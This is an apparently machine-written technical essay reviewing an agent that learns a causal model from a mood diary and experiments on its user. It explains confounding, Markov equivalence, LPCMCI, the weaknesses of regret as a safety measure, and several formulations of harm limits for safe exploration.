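# Limiting the harm of an AI agent's randomised experiments with its own learned causal model

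## Interventions, causal models and the cost of learning by trying

Causal learning means using data to work out which variables in a system affect which others, in order to predict what changing one of them will do. A software agent can learn this by watching the system, or by changing a variable, recording what follows, and correcting its picture of the system. Some of these changes will make matters worse, and the agent finds out only afterwards.

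Reiser (2022), in *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control*, starts with a small example. An agent has one person's daily records of things such as mood, exercise, sleep and weather, and it has to recommend something that will improve the person's mood. The records show better moods on days with more exercise. Exercise may lift mood, low mood may keep the person at home, or sunny weather may both cheer them up and get them outdoors. Several of these effects may also occur together. Advice to exercise more helps only if exercise itself lifts mood.

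More records of the same kind won't settle the matter. Reiser calls the task ill-posed even with an infinite amount of passive data. The order of events sometimes helps, since a later change cannot cause an earlier one. But most people would log their mood once a day at best, and music can change a mood within minutes, so cause and effect end up with the same date.

### Seeing a value and setting it

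A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, saying how each variable is produced by its direct causes and by noise. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a three-variable model of a job-training programme, and the mood case has the same shape. With W for weather, X for exercise and Y for mood:

- W = f_W(noise_W)
- X = f_X(W, noise_X)
- Y = f_Y(W, X, noise_Y)

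The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves out. Each equation runs one way, from causes on the right to effect on the left, so the equals sign is a little misleading. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a symptom y that depends on the severity x of a disease, y = βx + u. Rearranging this to put x on the left is valid algebra, but it wrongly suggests that the symptom causes the disease. A causal graph removes the ambiguity with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here W → X, W → Y and X → Y. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out any direct effect, whereas an included arrow allows an effect of any size, even zero.

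Weather in this graph is a confounder, a common cause of the variable the agent might change and of the outcome. A mediator lies on the path from that variable to the outcome, as sleep would if exercise improved sleep and sleep improved mood. To find the effect of exercise, the agent should compare days with the same weather, but if it compares only days after equally good sleep, it misses any effect exercise has through sleep. The agent cannot tell a confounder from a mediator using correlations alone. Pearl points out that a mediator passes the usual statistical test for a confounder because it is also associated with both treatment and outcome.

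An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, this replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X.

Some made-up numbers show why this differs from waiting until X happens to equal x. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and the person behaves like this:

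| | Sunny days | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with exercise | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a good mood with exercise | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a good mood without exercise | 70% | 30% |

Exercise raises the chance of a good mood by ten percentage points whatever the weather. But four fifths of the exercise days are sunny, so the recorded mood is good on 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of them. Only a fifth of the other days are sunny, so the recorded mood is good on 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% of those, which makes the gap in the records 34 points.

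Now let the agent set exercise itself. The weather no longer has any say in who exercises when, so half the exercise days are sunny, as are half the others. The chances of a good mood become 60% and 50%, and the gap is the true ten points. Wang and colleagues give the general formulas behind the two calculations, which in this notation are:

- Seen: E[Y | X = x] = Σ_w P(w | x) · E[Y | x, w]
- Set: E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_w P(w) · E[Y | x, w]

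Only the weights differ, because observing X = x gives evidence about the weather and setting X = x does not.

One variable can be perfectly correlated with another and have no effect on it. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which X and Y both copy a hidden common cause U, with no arrow from X to Y. An agent that observes X = 1 can be certain that Y = 1. But if the agent sets X itself, Y will equal 1 exactly as often as U does, whether X is set to 1 or 0.

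All this assumes that the other equations stay the same when the agent replaces one of them, an assumption known as autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn that it can fail, because a treatment may change people's behaviour or the way they report the outcome. For example, someone who exercises because an app told them to may rate their mood differently from someone who exercises because they felt like it.

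### What observation leaves open

To use the formula for setting, the agent must already know that weather is a confounder and must have measured it. Usually it has only the records. It can learn from them the strength of the correlations and the pattern of independence, meaning which correlations vanish when it compares only cases with the same value of some other variable.

Three variables in a row, A – B – C, with no direct link between A and C, can be connected by arrows in four ways. In the two chains, A → B → C and A ← B ← C, and in the fork, A ← B → C, A and C are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of B. In the collider, A → B ← C, A and C are unrelated overall and become related once B is held fixed. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If a listener is told that at least one coin came up tails and then sees heads on one, they know the other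 is tails.

So the records here can only separate the collider from the rest. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives the general rule that two graphs fit the same probability distributions if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes have no link between them. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. The chain and the fork are equivalent because, by Bayes' rule, P(a)P(b | a) equals P(b)P(a | b), so any probabilities that fill in one graph can be converted into probabilities that fill in the other.

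Suppose exercise and mood are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among days with equally good sleep. Exercise may improve sleep, which improves mood (a chain), or good sleep may make the person both more likely to exercise and happier, while exercise has no effect on mood (a fork). Both explanations fit these observations equally well, but advice to exercise improves mood only if the chain is correct. Both remain candidate graphs, meaning causal graphs that the agent's data and assumptions have not ruled out.

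The number of candidate graphs depends on what sort of graph is realistic. Averaged over all graphs without cycles or hidden common causes, the equivalence classes are small. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) cites enumerations of small graphs that found fewer than four members per class on average. But nearly all the graphs in that average are dense, with arrows between most pairs of variables, and Jahn and colleagues expect useful real-world structures to be sparse. For sparse random graphs, where each variable has only a few links, they prove that the expected number of equivalent graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables. With hidden common causes it grows faster still, at least as 2 to the power of some constant times the square of the number of variables. A mood diary surely has hidden common causes, so the small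 average is a poor guide to how many candidates it would leave.

Extra assumptions can shorten the list. Wang and colleagues mention restrictions on the mathematical form of the equations, which sometimes reveal a causal direction that independence alone leaves open. Even inferring a graph from the independences requires an assumption, called faithfulness, that no two causal paths cancel out. If exercise improved the person's sleep but took away an evening with friends, and the two effects on mood were equal and opposite, the records would show no connection between exercise and mood, and the agent would wrongly drop exercise from the model. Exact cancellation is extremely rare in theory, but near-cancellation is less rare, and the agent could not tell the two apart with a few months of data.

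### What a coin toss adds

Suppose instead that a coin decides each morning whether the person exercises. This is a randomised intervention, one whose value is drawn by chance. Eberhardt and Scheines explain in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that the coin replaces everything that used to determine exercise, including causes that nobody measured or thought of. If the person does as the coin dictates, then over enough days the weather, last night's sleep and yesterday's quarrel balance out between days with heads and days with tails, and any remaining difference in mood comes from exercise.

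The agent can therefore use the coin to distinguish the chain from the fork. Heads days end in better moods if exercise works through sleep, but not if sleep was driving both. The agent can't use the coin to learn whether mood had been driving exercise or weather had been driving both, since heads and tails days look alike in either case. But it doesn't need to know, because the advice to exercise is useless in both cases.

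Randomising a variable hides what normally causes it. Eberhardt and Scheines consider a system in which A causes B and both cause C. An experimenter who randomises C removes the influence of A and B on it, so the experiment provides no evidence that either one affects C. A and B remain correlated, but the correlation doesn't reveal which causes the other. An agent that randomises the wrong variable can therefore run a flawless experiment and learn almost nothing about the structure it cares about.

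Working out a whole graph therefore takes several experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that N variables require N − 1 experiments in the worst case if each experiment randomises one variable, and log₂(N) + 1 if each can randomise any number of them. For eight variables, that means seven experiments in the first case and four in the second. These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no biased selection of the data. They also assume that each experiment gives exact answers, so a single experiment could require months of coin tosses for one person. The counts don't include the effects of the experiments on that person.

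### Regret, and what an average hides

Reiser lists some drawbacks of trials. They are slow and expensive, a new drug may have severe side effects, and in the COVID-19 vaccine trials some volunteers received a placebo while others got the vaccine. An agent that experiments while it works repeatedly faces the same conflict between exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploration, which is taking an action to learn from the result even though it may turn out worse. An agent that only exploits can keep repeating a mediocre action because it never tried anything else, while one that only explores never uses what it has learned. Reiser's algorithm is designed to do both at once by randomising the value of whichever variable looks most useful.

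The usual score for such an agent is regret, the gap between the outcome the agent got and the outcome the best available intervention would have given. Over T days the average regret is

(1/T) · Σ_t (best achievable outcome on day t − outcome on day t).

Regret is a sensible measure of how fast an agent learns, but a poor guide to safety. For example, two agents might each advise a person for 100 days, with mood scored from 0 to 100. The first leaves the person one point short of the best achievable mood every day, so its average regret is 1.0. The second gives perfect advice on 98 days but leaves the person 40 points short on each of the other two, so its average regret is 80/100 = 0.8. The second agent has lower regret, but few people would choose it for themselves.

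Regret also compares the agent with the best possible action, which is the wrong comparison for measuring harm. If a person would score 50 left alone and 60 with the best possible advice, an agent that leaves them at 50 has a regret of ten but has harmed nobody. Measuring harm requires a carefully chosen baseline, usually leaving the system alone or continuing current practice. One can then set a harm limit, which specifies the largest loss relative to the baseline that an experiment may cause and the probability with which the loss must stay within that limit.

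The agent then has to respect the limit before it acts, when it has no data on the action it is considering, so it uses the forecasts from its candidate models. Suppose the limit is a loss of five points of mood, and the agent is considering a daily twenty-minute walk and a daily fifteen-kilometre run. One model forecasts a gain from either, and another forecasts no change. A third, in which hard exercise ruins the person's sleep, forecasts a loss of two points from the walk and twenty from the run. The agent may experiment with the walk, which stays within the limit under every remaining model, but not with the run. If the results rule out the third model, the range of permitted experiments grows.

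One attractive way to limit an agent's experiments is to use the spread among the models it still considers possible, because an ignorant agent would be confined to small steps and allowed larger ones as it learned. But the spread covers only the models the agent considers, and its assumptions determine which models those are. An agent that assumes every common cause is measured will never consider a graph with a hidden one, however many days of records it collects. Pearl makes the general point that conclusions remain sensitive to such assumptions whatever the sample size, and that checking them takes an experiment.

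## Learning a causal model and randomising its most promising variable

Reiser designed the agent with a particular app in mind. Reiser (2022), in *Predicting and Visualizing Daily Mood of People Using Tracking Data*, describes InsightMe, which collects data from a person's devices and online services and shows how they relate to that person's mood. One person's data gave correlations between daily mood and sleep, exercise, nutrition, weather, air quality, screen time and work. The thesis takes the further step of recommending changes and learning from what happens when the person follows them. The agent repeats the following loop:

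1. It records the latest values of all the measured variables.
2. It looks at the days on which it set a variable itself and tests what changed as a result.
3. It combines those test results with the data from ordinary days to draw a causal graph, usually with some arrows undecided.
4. It turns every way of completing the graph into a set of equations, and simulates each permitted intervention in each set.
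5. It picks the variable and value with the best forecast.
6. It sets the variable either to that value or, with a probability that falls over time, to the variable's median.

Nothing in this loop limits harm. The agent computes or collects much of the information needed to limit harm, including forecasts of losses and the measured effects of its own actions, but makes little use of it.

### From diary entries to an unfinished graph

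The graph comes from LPCMCI (Latent PCMCI), an algorithm for time series in which some causes are unmeasured. Gerhardus and Runge introduced it in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*. The algorithm first links every variable to every other, both within a day and across days, up to a maximum delay that the researcher chooses. Causes can't come after their effects, so links between days have an arrowhead at the later end from the start. The algorithm then tests each pair and deletes the link if the correlation vanishes among cases with the same values of some other variables. It directs many of the surviving links by identifying colliders, which leave a pattern of independence that chains and forks don't.

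These tests are weak when variables persist from day to day. Mood and sleep, for example, each tend to resemble their values from the day before, which adds variation unrelated to the link between them. The tests can then miss a real link. Gerhardus and Runge give an example in which a variable Y affects another variable Z one step later. SVAR-FCI, an older algorithm, often deletes that link and then stops holding Y from one step earlier fixed in later tests. Y from two steps earlier therefore still correlates with Z, and the algorithm falsely links them.

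To address this, they hold the known direct causes of both variables fixed in every test, which removes much of the persistence. They prove that this never lowers the measure of association that determines whether a link is kept, and that it raises the measure under a fairly weak condition. But the method requires some causes to be identified before the search for them is complete. The algorithm therefore gives some links a direction while it is still deleting others, then restarts from the full set of links, keeping the causes it has found so far.

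The result is a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of a link carries a mark. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not affect the one at the other end, directly or indirectly. A plain tail means that it does, and a circle means that the data don't determine whether it does.

| Link | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|
| exercise → mood | Exercise affects mood. A hidden common cause may link them as well. |
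| exercise ↔ mood | Neither affects the other, and a hidden common cause links them. |
| exercise ∘→ mood | Mood does not affect exercise. Exercise may affect mood, a hidden common cause may link them, or both. |
| exercise ∘–∘ mood | Open at both ends. |

Filling in the circles in every way that agrees with the tests gives the agent's candidate graphs.

Besides faithfulness, LPCMCI assumes that the causal mechanisms stay the same over time, that there is no causal loop within a single time step, and that nothing in the system determines which days go unrecorded. Reiser gives counterexamples to the last two from the intended application. Music may change someone's mood, which then changes the music they choose, all within a day, and a person may skip the diary when in a bad mood. I expect both problems to come up constantly in a mood app.

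The algorithm makes many mistakes even on simulated data. Reiser (2022) tested it earlier in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* and found that it did much better than random guessing but remained far from optimal. It struggled most with delayed effects of one variable on another, such as a late run worsening the next day's mood.

### What the agent learns from its own interventions

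The agent correlates the values it has set with every other variable, on the same day and on the days that follow. For each correlation it computes a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the set variable had no effect. Reiser's rule for reading them is:

- p ≤ 0.05: the set variable is a cause of the other one.
- p ≥ 0.8: the set variable is not a cause of the other one.
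- Anything in between: no conclusion.

LPCMCI then starts with these conclusions already marked on its graph, and uses only the ordinary days for its own tests.

The 0.8 threshold is the questionable part, because a large p-value is poor evidence that an effect is absent. If there is no effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.8 in one test out of five. A real effect as large as the standard error of its estimate still gives p ≥ 0.8 in about 12% of standard two-sided tests. The agent also repeats its tests as data come in, so a weak effect has several chances to be missed. Reiser acknowledges the problem and suggests that Bayes factors, which can measure evidence for an absent effect as well as against it, might work better. The 0.8 threshold gave the best results of the six Reiser tried.

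In the simulations, 97.2% of the agent's "not a cause" conclusions were correct, but it found only 6.2% of the true non-links. It found 48% of the true causal links, and 66.3% of its claimed links were real. About a third of the claimed links were false, despite the test's 5% threshold, because most pairs of variables in a sparse system have no causal link. Suppose 15 of 100 tested pairs are causal. Finding 48% of them gives about seven true links, while a 5% false-alarm rate among the other 85 gives about four false ones.

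LPCMCI can delete links, and it deleted 45% of the correct links that the agent had established by experiment, because tests on the ordinary days wrongly found independence. It cannot add links, so all the "not a cause" conclusions remained, including the wrong ones.

A wrong conclusion about a variable's effect can be permanent. Suppose exercise is the best way to improve someone's mood, but the first few exercise days happen to coincide with bad news. The correlation comes out near zero, and the agent concludes that exercise doesn't affect mood. It then stops recommending exercise, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Reiser calls this a strong downside and suggests choosing the variable partly at random or letting the exploratory draws switch to other variables.

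With this error, Reiser's agent only misses an improvement, because it leaves the variable alone. The error would be more dangerous if a harm limit relied on the model. If the model wrongly showed that a variable had no effect on the outcome, the forecast loss would be zero at every value, and the limit would allow the agent to set the variable to anything.

The agent also discards the direction of the effects it measures. Its experiments tell LPCMCI whether one variable affects another, while the strength and sign of the effect come from LPCMCI's own tests, which use only the ordinary days. A hidden common cause can give those days the wrong sign. Suppose a person's mood averages 70 on free days and 50 on working days, and that an evening's drinking lowers it by 5 on either. The person drinks on 80% of free days and 20% of working days, half of all days are free, and the diary doesn't record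 which. The averages in the diary are:

- Drinking days: 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 45 = 61
- Other days: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

Drinking therefore appears to raise mood by seven points. When the agent then experiments with drinking, mood falls by five points on the days with more drinking, the p-value drops below 0.05, and the agent correctly concludes that drinking affects mood. But its planning equation still has the positive coefficient estimated from ordinary days, so it keeps recommending drinking. Reiser expects wrong effect sizes to improve with more data, but in the algorithm as the thesis describes it, the only new data used for this estimate come from more ordinary days, on which drinking and free time still go together.

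This seems to me the design's most serious weakness in limiting harm. It is also one of the easier to fix, since the agent already has the measurements needed.

### Following the most optimistic graph

To compare interventions, the agent turns each candidate graph into a structural causal model with linear equations. It sets the strength of each link to the smallest partial correlation that LPCMCI found while testing that link. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables when certain others are held fixed. Taking the smallest value is sensible for deciding whether a link exists, but using it to predict the effects of an intervention tends to underestimate them, and therefore the losses too.

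The equations leave out noise and the unmeasured variables. Each simulation gives one number, the average outcome over some period if the agent held the variable at the chosen value throughout. The agent can use this number to rank interventions, but not to check a harm limit that includes a probability. For that, it would need to know how often a loss of, say, five points occurs, and a model without noise gives no frequencies.

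The best intervention often differs between candidate graphs. LPCMCI determines only whether each graph is compatible with the tests, so it does not rank them by plausibility. Reiser chooses among them by optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent finds the best intervention in each graph and follows the graph with the highest forecast. If one graph predicts a slight improvement from A and another a large one from B, the agent tries B, because it will either find a good intervention or learn that the second graph was wrong.

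In the previous section's choice between a daily walk and a fifteen-kilometre run, one model forecasts a gain from either. If that model forecasts a larger gain from the run, Reiser's agent recommends the run. The agent also simulates the run under the model in which hard exercise ruins the person's sleep, and gets a loss of twenty points, but its decision ignores this forecast. A pessimistic rule could use the same simulations but compare the interventions by their worst forecasts.

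An optimistic agent is slow to correct its mistakes, even when they do little harm. In one of Reiser's examples, the target variable has a single useful cause but correlates more strongly with another variable, which the target influences. LPCMCI gets the direction of that influence wrong, so the agent intervenes on the wrong variable ten times before its tests show no effect and it switches to the right one. With an intervention every fourth day, as in most of Reiser's simulations, ten attempts would take about forty days. These interventions leave the target unchanged, but harmful ones would keep hurting the person until the agent recognised its mistake.

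Taken literally, one line of the printed pseudocode could greatly increase harm. The search for the best intervention compares the absolute value of each predicted outcome with the largest so far. It would therefore rank a predicted outcome of −8 above one of +5, and the agent would choose an intervention because its predicted loss was large. The equations in the same chapter maximise the signed outcome, so the absolute value may be a mistake. The results also suggest this, because Reiser's agent did better than no intervention. The simulated variables vary around zero, so an agent that ignored the sign would lower the target about as often as it raised it and gain nothing on average. The thesis doesn't state which version ran, so anyone who reuses the code should check that line first.

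### Which values the agent tries

Having chosen a variable, the agent draws its value by chance. With probability 1 − ε it uses the value with the best forecast, and with probability ε it uses the variable's median, so that it has something to compare the best value with. It starts with ε = 0.5 and multiplies it by 0.99 at each time step, which brings it to about 0.07 after 200 steps. If the agent intervenes on every fourth of those steps, it makes 50 interventions, of which about 11 use the median and 39 the supposedly best value. (A falling ε also makes the comparison less balanced over time, which has a statistical cost.)

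Reiser chose the median as the alternative to the best value out of concern for the user. An alternative further from the best value would make differences in the outcome easier to detect, but users might be dissatisfied as soon as following the advice left them worse off than doing nothing. Using the median is the design's main protection against harm, and it protects the user only on the exploratory draws.

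In a linear model, more of a variable either always helps or always hurts, so the best predicted value is at one end of the permitted range, and the agent simulates only the two ends. This makes exploitation riskier than exploration, the reverse of what people usually expect. Exploration sets the variable to an ordinary value, while exploitation sets it to one that the person rarely experiences, based on the graph that predicts the best outcome. A harm limit therefore has to apply to exploitation too. If it applied only to exploratory draws, it would cover about 11 of those 50 interventions and miss the more dangerous ones.

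The ends of the range come from past values of the variable. The agent fits a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the measurements and takes its 5th and 95th percentiles:

lowest value = mean − 1.645 × standard deviation

highest value = mean + 1.645 × standard deviation

For someone who sleeps seven hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, the range is about 5.4 to 8.6 hours. Reiser uses percentiles to avoid depending on background knowledge and advises researchers to adapt the bounds to their application.

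Such a range offers some protection, because the agent won't recommend two hours of sleep or a marathon to someone who has never come near either. But the range depends only on how familiar a value is, not on the predicted loss. If the most optimistic graph contains a negative effect of sleep on mood, perhaps because the person sleeps longest when they are low, the agent will recommend 5.4 hours even if every other candidate graph predicts a bad result.

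Keeping to values the person has experienced before is also a limited safeguard, because they experienced those values under different conditions. They may have slept 5.4 hours when they weren't tired, or before a holiday. About one night in twenty was that short or shorter, but the agent could ask for such a night on 39 of 200 nights. The range also restricts only the value itself, not how far it is from what the person would otherwise have done that day. Reiser prefers recommending 10,000 steps to recommending 5,000 more than usual, because nobody knows in advance what the person would otherwise have done. But for a person with flu who would have walked 500 steps, 10,000 is a very large change.

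The agent's own experiments could widen the range. Reiser fits the Gaussian to the measured series and doesn't mention leaving out the days on which the agent chose the value. If those days count, and the person has slept 5.4 hours on a fifth of the nights at the agent's request, the mean falls to about 6.7 hours, the standard deviation rises to 1.1, and the lower end of the range becomes 4.8 hours. The agent would then be allowed to run harsher experiments because it had run the earlier ones, whatever they did to the person's mood.

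The linear equations also cannot represent an effect that changes direction. For example, very short and very long nights might both leave someone worse off than seven hours of sleep would. None of the candidate graphs would predict a loss at both extremes, whichever way their arrows point, so even a pessimistic rule would miss this harm if it chose only among these models.

### Results in simulated systems

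Reiser tested the agent on simulated systems because nobody knows the true causal graph behind a real person's diary, so the agent's answers couldn't be checked. For each setting, the program generated 500 random linear systems with seven variables, of which the agent could see five. Each variable depended on its own previous value, and a few moderately strong links connected the variables. Most links acted within the same time step, and the rest acted one step later. The agent watched for 50 steps and then ran for 200, intervening on every fourth step.

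The main comparison is between three sources of information about the effects of interventions:

| Constraints given to LPCMCI | Interventions on the optimal variable | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None (original algorithm) | 53.6% | 1.2 |
| Found by the agent's own experiments | 60.9% | 1.0 |
| The true ones, supplied by the simulation | 84.6% | not reported |

The agent could intervene on four variables, so a random choice would have found the optimal one at most a quarter of the time. Most of the agent's success therefore comes from observation, and its experiments add about seven percentage points. Perfect constraints would have added 31 points, which suggests that the idea is sound but the agent's tests recover only a small part of the available information. Even with perfect constraints, the agent chose wrongly about 15% of the time, because LPCMCI can still delete true links and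 misjudge their strength.

Average regret was 1.7 when the agent never intervened. The original algorithm reduced this by 0.5 and the extended one by 0.7. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the experiments, because the extended version gives up some reward whenever it draws the median as a comparison value, while the original always plays what looks best.

Regret fell from 1.2 with five initial observations to 0.8 with 625. That drop is twice as large as the one the agent achieved by learning from its experiments, and observation puts nobody at risk. Reiser also reports a regret of 1.0, to one decimal place, both when the agent intervened at every step and when it intervened at every fourth, the default. On these figures, quadrupling the number of interventions made very little difference. I wouldn't rely on these results too heavily, since the thesis changes one setting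 at a time and the figures are rounded, but they suggest that a cautious designer could begin with long observation and infrequent experiments without much loss in performance.

All these figures are averages, first over the steps of a run and then over 500 systems. The thesis doesn't report the largest loss in any run, or how often an intervention made the target worse than it would have been without one. The same simulations could have provided both, because the program had the true equations and could have computed what would have happened without the agent.

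The test systems also excluded some dangers. The program discarded any random system whose values didn't settle into a stable pattern, as can happen when feedback loops produce trends. That is reasonable when the algorithm assumes stable mechanisms, but systems in which the effect of a small change keeps growing are among those where a randomised intervention could do the most harm. All the systems were linear, like the agent's own models, so the simulations couldn't test what happens when moderate amounts of something help and large amounts hurt. No real users took part. Reiser also didn't compare the agent with any method from safe reinforcement learning, so the thesis provides no evidence on how much a limit on harm would have increased regret.

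### Later work

The thesis version of LPCMCI runs its own tests only on data from ordinary days, and Reiser suggested including some of the intervention data. *CAnDOIT* (Castri, Mghames and colleagues, 2024) uses all of it. For each variable that an experimenter sets, the method adds an artificial "context" variable to the graph. On ordinary days the context variable is zero and the real variable follows its usual causes. During an intervention the context variable holds the chosen value and overrides those causes. A single graph then describes both situations, so the algorithm can run every test on the combined data. Castri and colleagues report that *CAnDOIT* produced more accurate graphs than existing methods on random synthetic systems and in a simulated robot-manipulation task.

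CAnDOIT doesn't choose interventions, so it replaces only the learning half of Reiser's agent. Castri and colleagues assume that nothing in the system influences the context variables, as when an experimenter plans all the interventions before taking any measurements. Reiser's agent, however, picks the variable, and the end of its range, by analysing what has happened so far. Only the final draw between the best value and the median is random. Anyone combining the two would have to show that CAnDOIT's tests remain valid when past outcomes influence the next experiment.

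In 2025, Varidel and colleagues at the University of Sydney set out to build a causal recommendation system for digital mental health tools. They argued that purely predictive AI can treat a confounded correlation as the effect of a recommendation.

Self-E, an app based on research by Nediyana Daskalova, Jeff Huang and others, randomises what its users do each day and estimates the effects on outcomes such as sleep, mood, energy and productivity. Users select and customise the experiments themselves, so someone who knows that short nights make them ill can informally limit the harm by declining to test short nights.

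In Reiser's agent, that kind of knowledge can only go in the list of permitted interventions, which the researcher writes and can use to exclude a variable or narrow its range. Reiser names this crudeness as a limitation, because some interventions are so expensive that they are worth proposing only when the expected effect is large, and the list can't express that. It can't express degrees of risk either, so a 5.4-hour night of sleep is either permitted or not, regardless of what the agent has learned about its effects.

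## Deciding what counts as harm

A list of permitted values can't express how bad a loss would be, so whoever deploys the agent has to specify that separately before the first experiment. The agent can't learn it, because a mood diary doesn't record how bad a day the person would accept for the sake of an experiment. The deployer has to choose a baseline, a formula for the limit and the outcomes the limit covers. These choices matter because the same ten days of behaviour can satisfy one reasonable formula and break another.

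Regret does not measure harm. Suppose a sleep app can recommend a bedtime of ten, eleven or midnight to a nurse who works nights. Her mood averages 55 when she sleeps in the mornings as usual, and 40 under the best of the three bedtimes. An agent that always picks the best of the three has zero regret but lowers her average mood by 15 points. Conversely, the person left at 50 who could have reached 60 was not harmed, even though the agent has regret.

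The nurse's case arises only because the app can't recommend her usual routine. If the baseline is among the agent's options, the best option is at least as good as the baseline, so on any given day the expected regret is at least as large as the expected harm. "Change nothing" is therefore worth including in the list of options.

### Choosing the baseline

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that no single baseline suits every case, and they leave the choice to the practitioner. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment from a patient who then dies has done harm, because the natural baseline is standard care. A bystander who gives no treatment has failed to help but has not done harm, because nobody expected them to treat anyone.

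For a healthy user of a mood app, the obvious baseline is leaving them alone. For a user who already follows a therapist's sleep plan, the baseline should be continuing that plan. If the baseline were still leaving them alone, the agent could undo everything the plan had achieved and the measured harm would be zero.

The deployer also needs to know how well the baseline performs. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) argues that this is a reasonable requirement when the baseline is a past strategy that has produced plenty of data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses data from an existing safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it, given the user's declared risk tolerance. A diary can supply a person's average mood, but the right baseline for a day with flu is lower, and an agent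 that ignores this will attribute the flu's effect on mood to its own advice.

"Current practice" should also refer to a fixed period before the agent started. If the deployer updates this baseline every month and allows a 5% loss each time, the person can end the year at 0.95¹² = 54% of their original level, even though no monthly loss exceeded the limit.

### Four ways to write the limit

Let b be the expected outcome under the baseline, m_t the expected outcome of the agent's action on day t, and Y_t the outcome that actually occurs. Four common forms of limit are:

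- **Per-step limit:** m_t ≥ b − c on every day.
- **Cumulative limit:** m_1 + … + m_t ≥ (1 − α) · t · b on every day.
- **Realised cap:** Σ_t max(0, b − Y_t) ≤ C.
- **Violation rate:** (number of days with Y_t < b − c) / (number of days) ≤ r.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, use the per-step limit and call the permitted loss, c, an "exploration budget". Moradipari and colleagues set c as a fraction of the baseline, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still does the same. The cumulative limit comes from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016). Its example is a fictional company that wants to test new web pages but can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below normal at any time.

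Now suppose an agent recommends a walk on nine days and a fifteen-kilometre run on the seventh. The baseline is 50 throughout.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mood | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 40 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Actual mood | 56 | 52 | 58 | 51 | 55 | 53 | 15 | 48 | 54 | 57 |

| Limit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
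| Per-step, c = 5 | 40 expected on day 7, minimum 45 | Broken |
| Cumulative, α = 10% | 364 expected by day 7, minimum 315 | Kept |
| Realised cap, C = 30 | 35 + 2 = 37 points lost | Broken |
| Violation rate, r = 10% | 1 day in 10 below 45 | Kept |

Only the cumulative limit depends on the order of the days. If the run had started on day 1, the agent would have broken that limit at once, with 40 points against a minimum of 45. By day 7 it had built up enough credit to cover the loss. Credit builds up even when the agent does nothing, because each day at the baseline adds five points more than the minimum. Nine days of leaving the person alone therefore allow a tenth day with an expected mood of zero. This makes sense for a company's revenue, since money earned in March can pay the bills in April, but a good week doesn't make up for a day of despair in the same way.

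The per-step limit avoids this problem, and Khezeli and Bitar note that meeting it with c = αb also meets the cumulative limit. But it covers only the expected outcome, m_t. The agent doesn't know m_t exactly, so they require it to stay above the minimum with a high probability, say 95%. Even then, the person's actual mood can fall below the minimum on more than 5% of days. If the expected mood is exactly 45 and good and bad luck are equally likely, the actual mood will be below 45 on about half of all days.

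Limits on actual outcomes directly restrict the harm done in unlucky runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares them with limits on expected damage in a small system where an agent earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time it moves left. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy moves left exactly five times. If the cap applies only to expected damage, the paper's optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time, and a short calculation shows that it does ten or more units of damage in about 16% of runs.

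The deployer must also decide whether gains can offset losses. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits actual outcomes but adds good and bad days together. The ten days above total 499 points, one short of the baseline's 500, so they would pass a 10% limit of this kind. The realised cap in the table counts only the losses. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar cap on accumulated costs, which must hold with probability 1. No mood app could guarantee this, because bad news can push a user's losses over the cap even when the agent does nothing.

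A violation rate allows for occasional bad luck, but it doesn't measure how bad a violation is, so day 7 would count the same at 44 as at 15. The period over which the rate is measured also matters. If each of 50 interventions has an independent 1% chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one is 39%. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, found the same problem with AI agents that use software tools. A safeguard kept the rate of harm per action within its limit, but a far higher proportion of complete tasks involved harm.

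*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a limit that requires the system to stay within safe conditions for a whole run with a given probability. This differs from limiting the expected number of violations. If 5% of runs have ten violations each and the rest have none, 95% of runs are safe, but the expected number is 0.5 per run. For a mood app, I would combine a per-step limit with a limit on the rate of severe losses, since neither lets the agent use earlier good days to offset a terrible one.

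### Worse off than one would have been

None of these formulas can separate a loss the agent caused from one that would have happened anyway. The person's mood on day 7 was 35 points below the baseline, but perhaps they had a quarrel that would have left their mood at 20 even without the run. In that case, the run lowered it by only five points.

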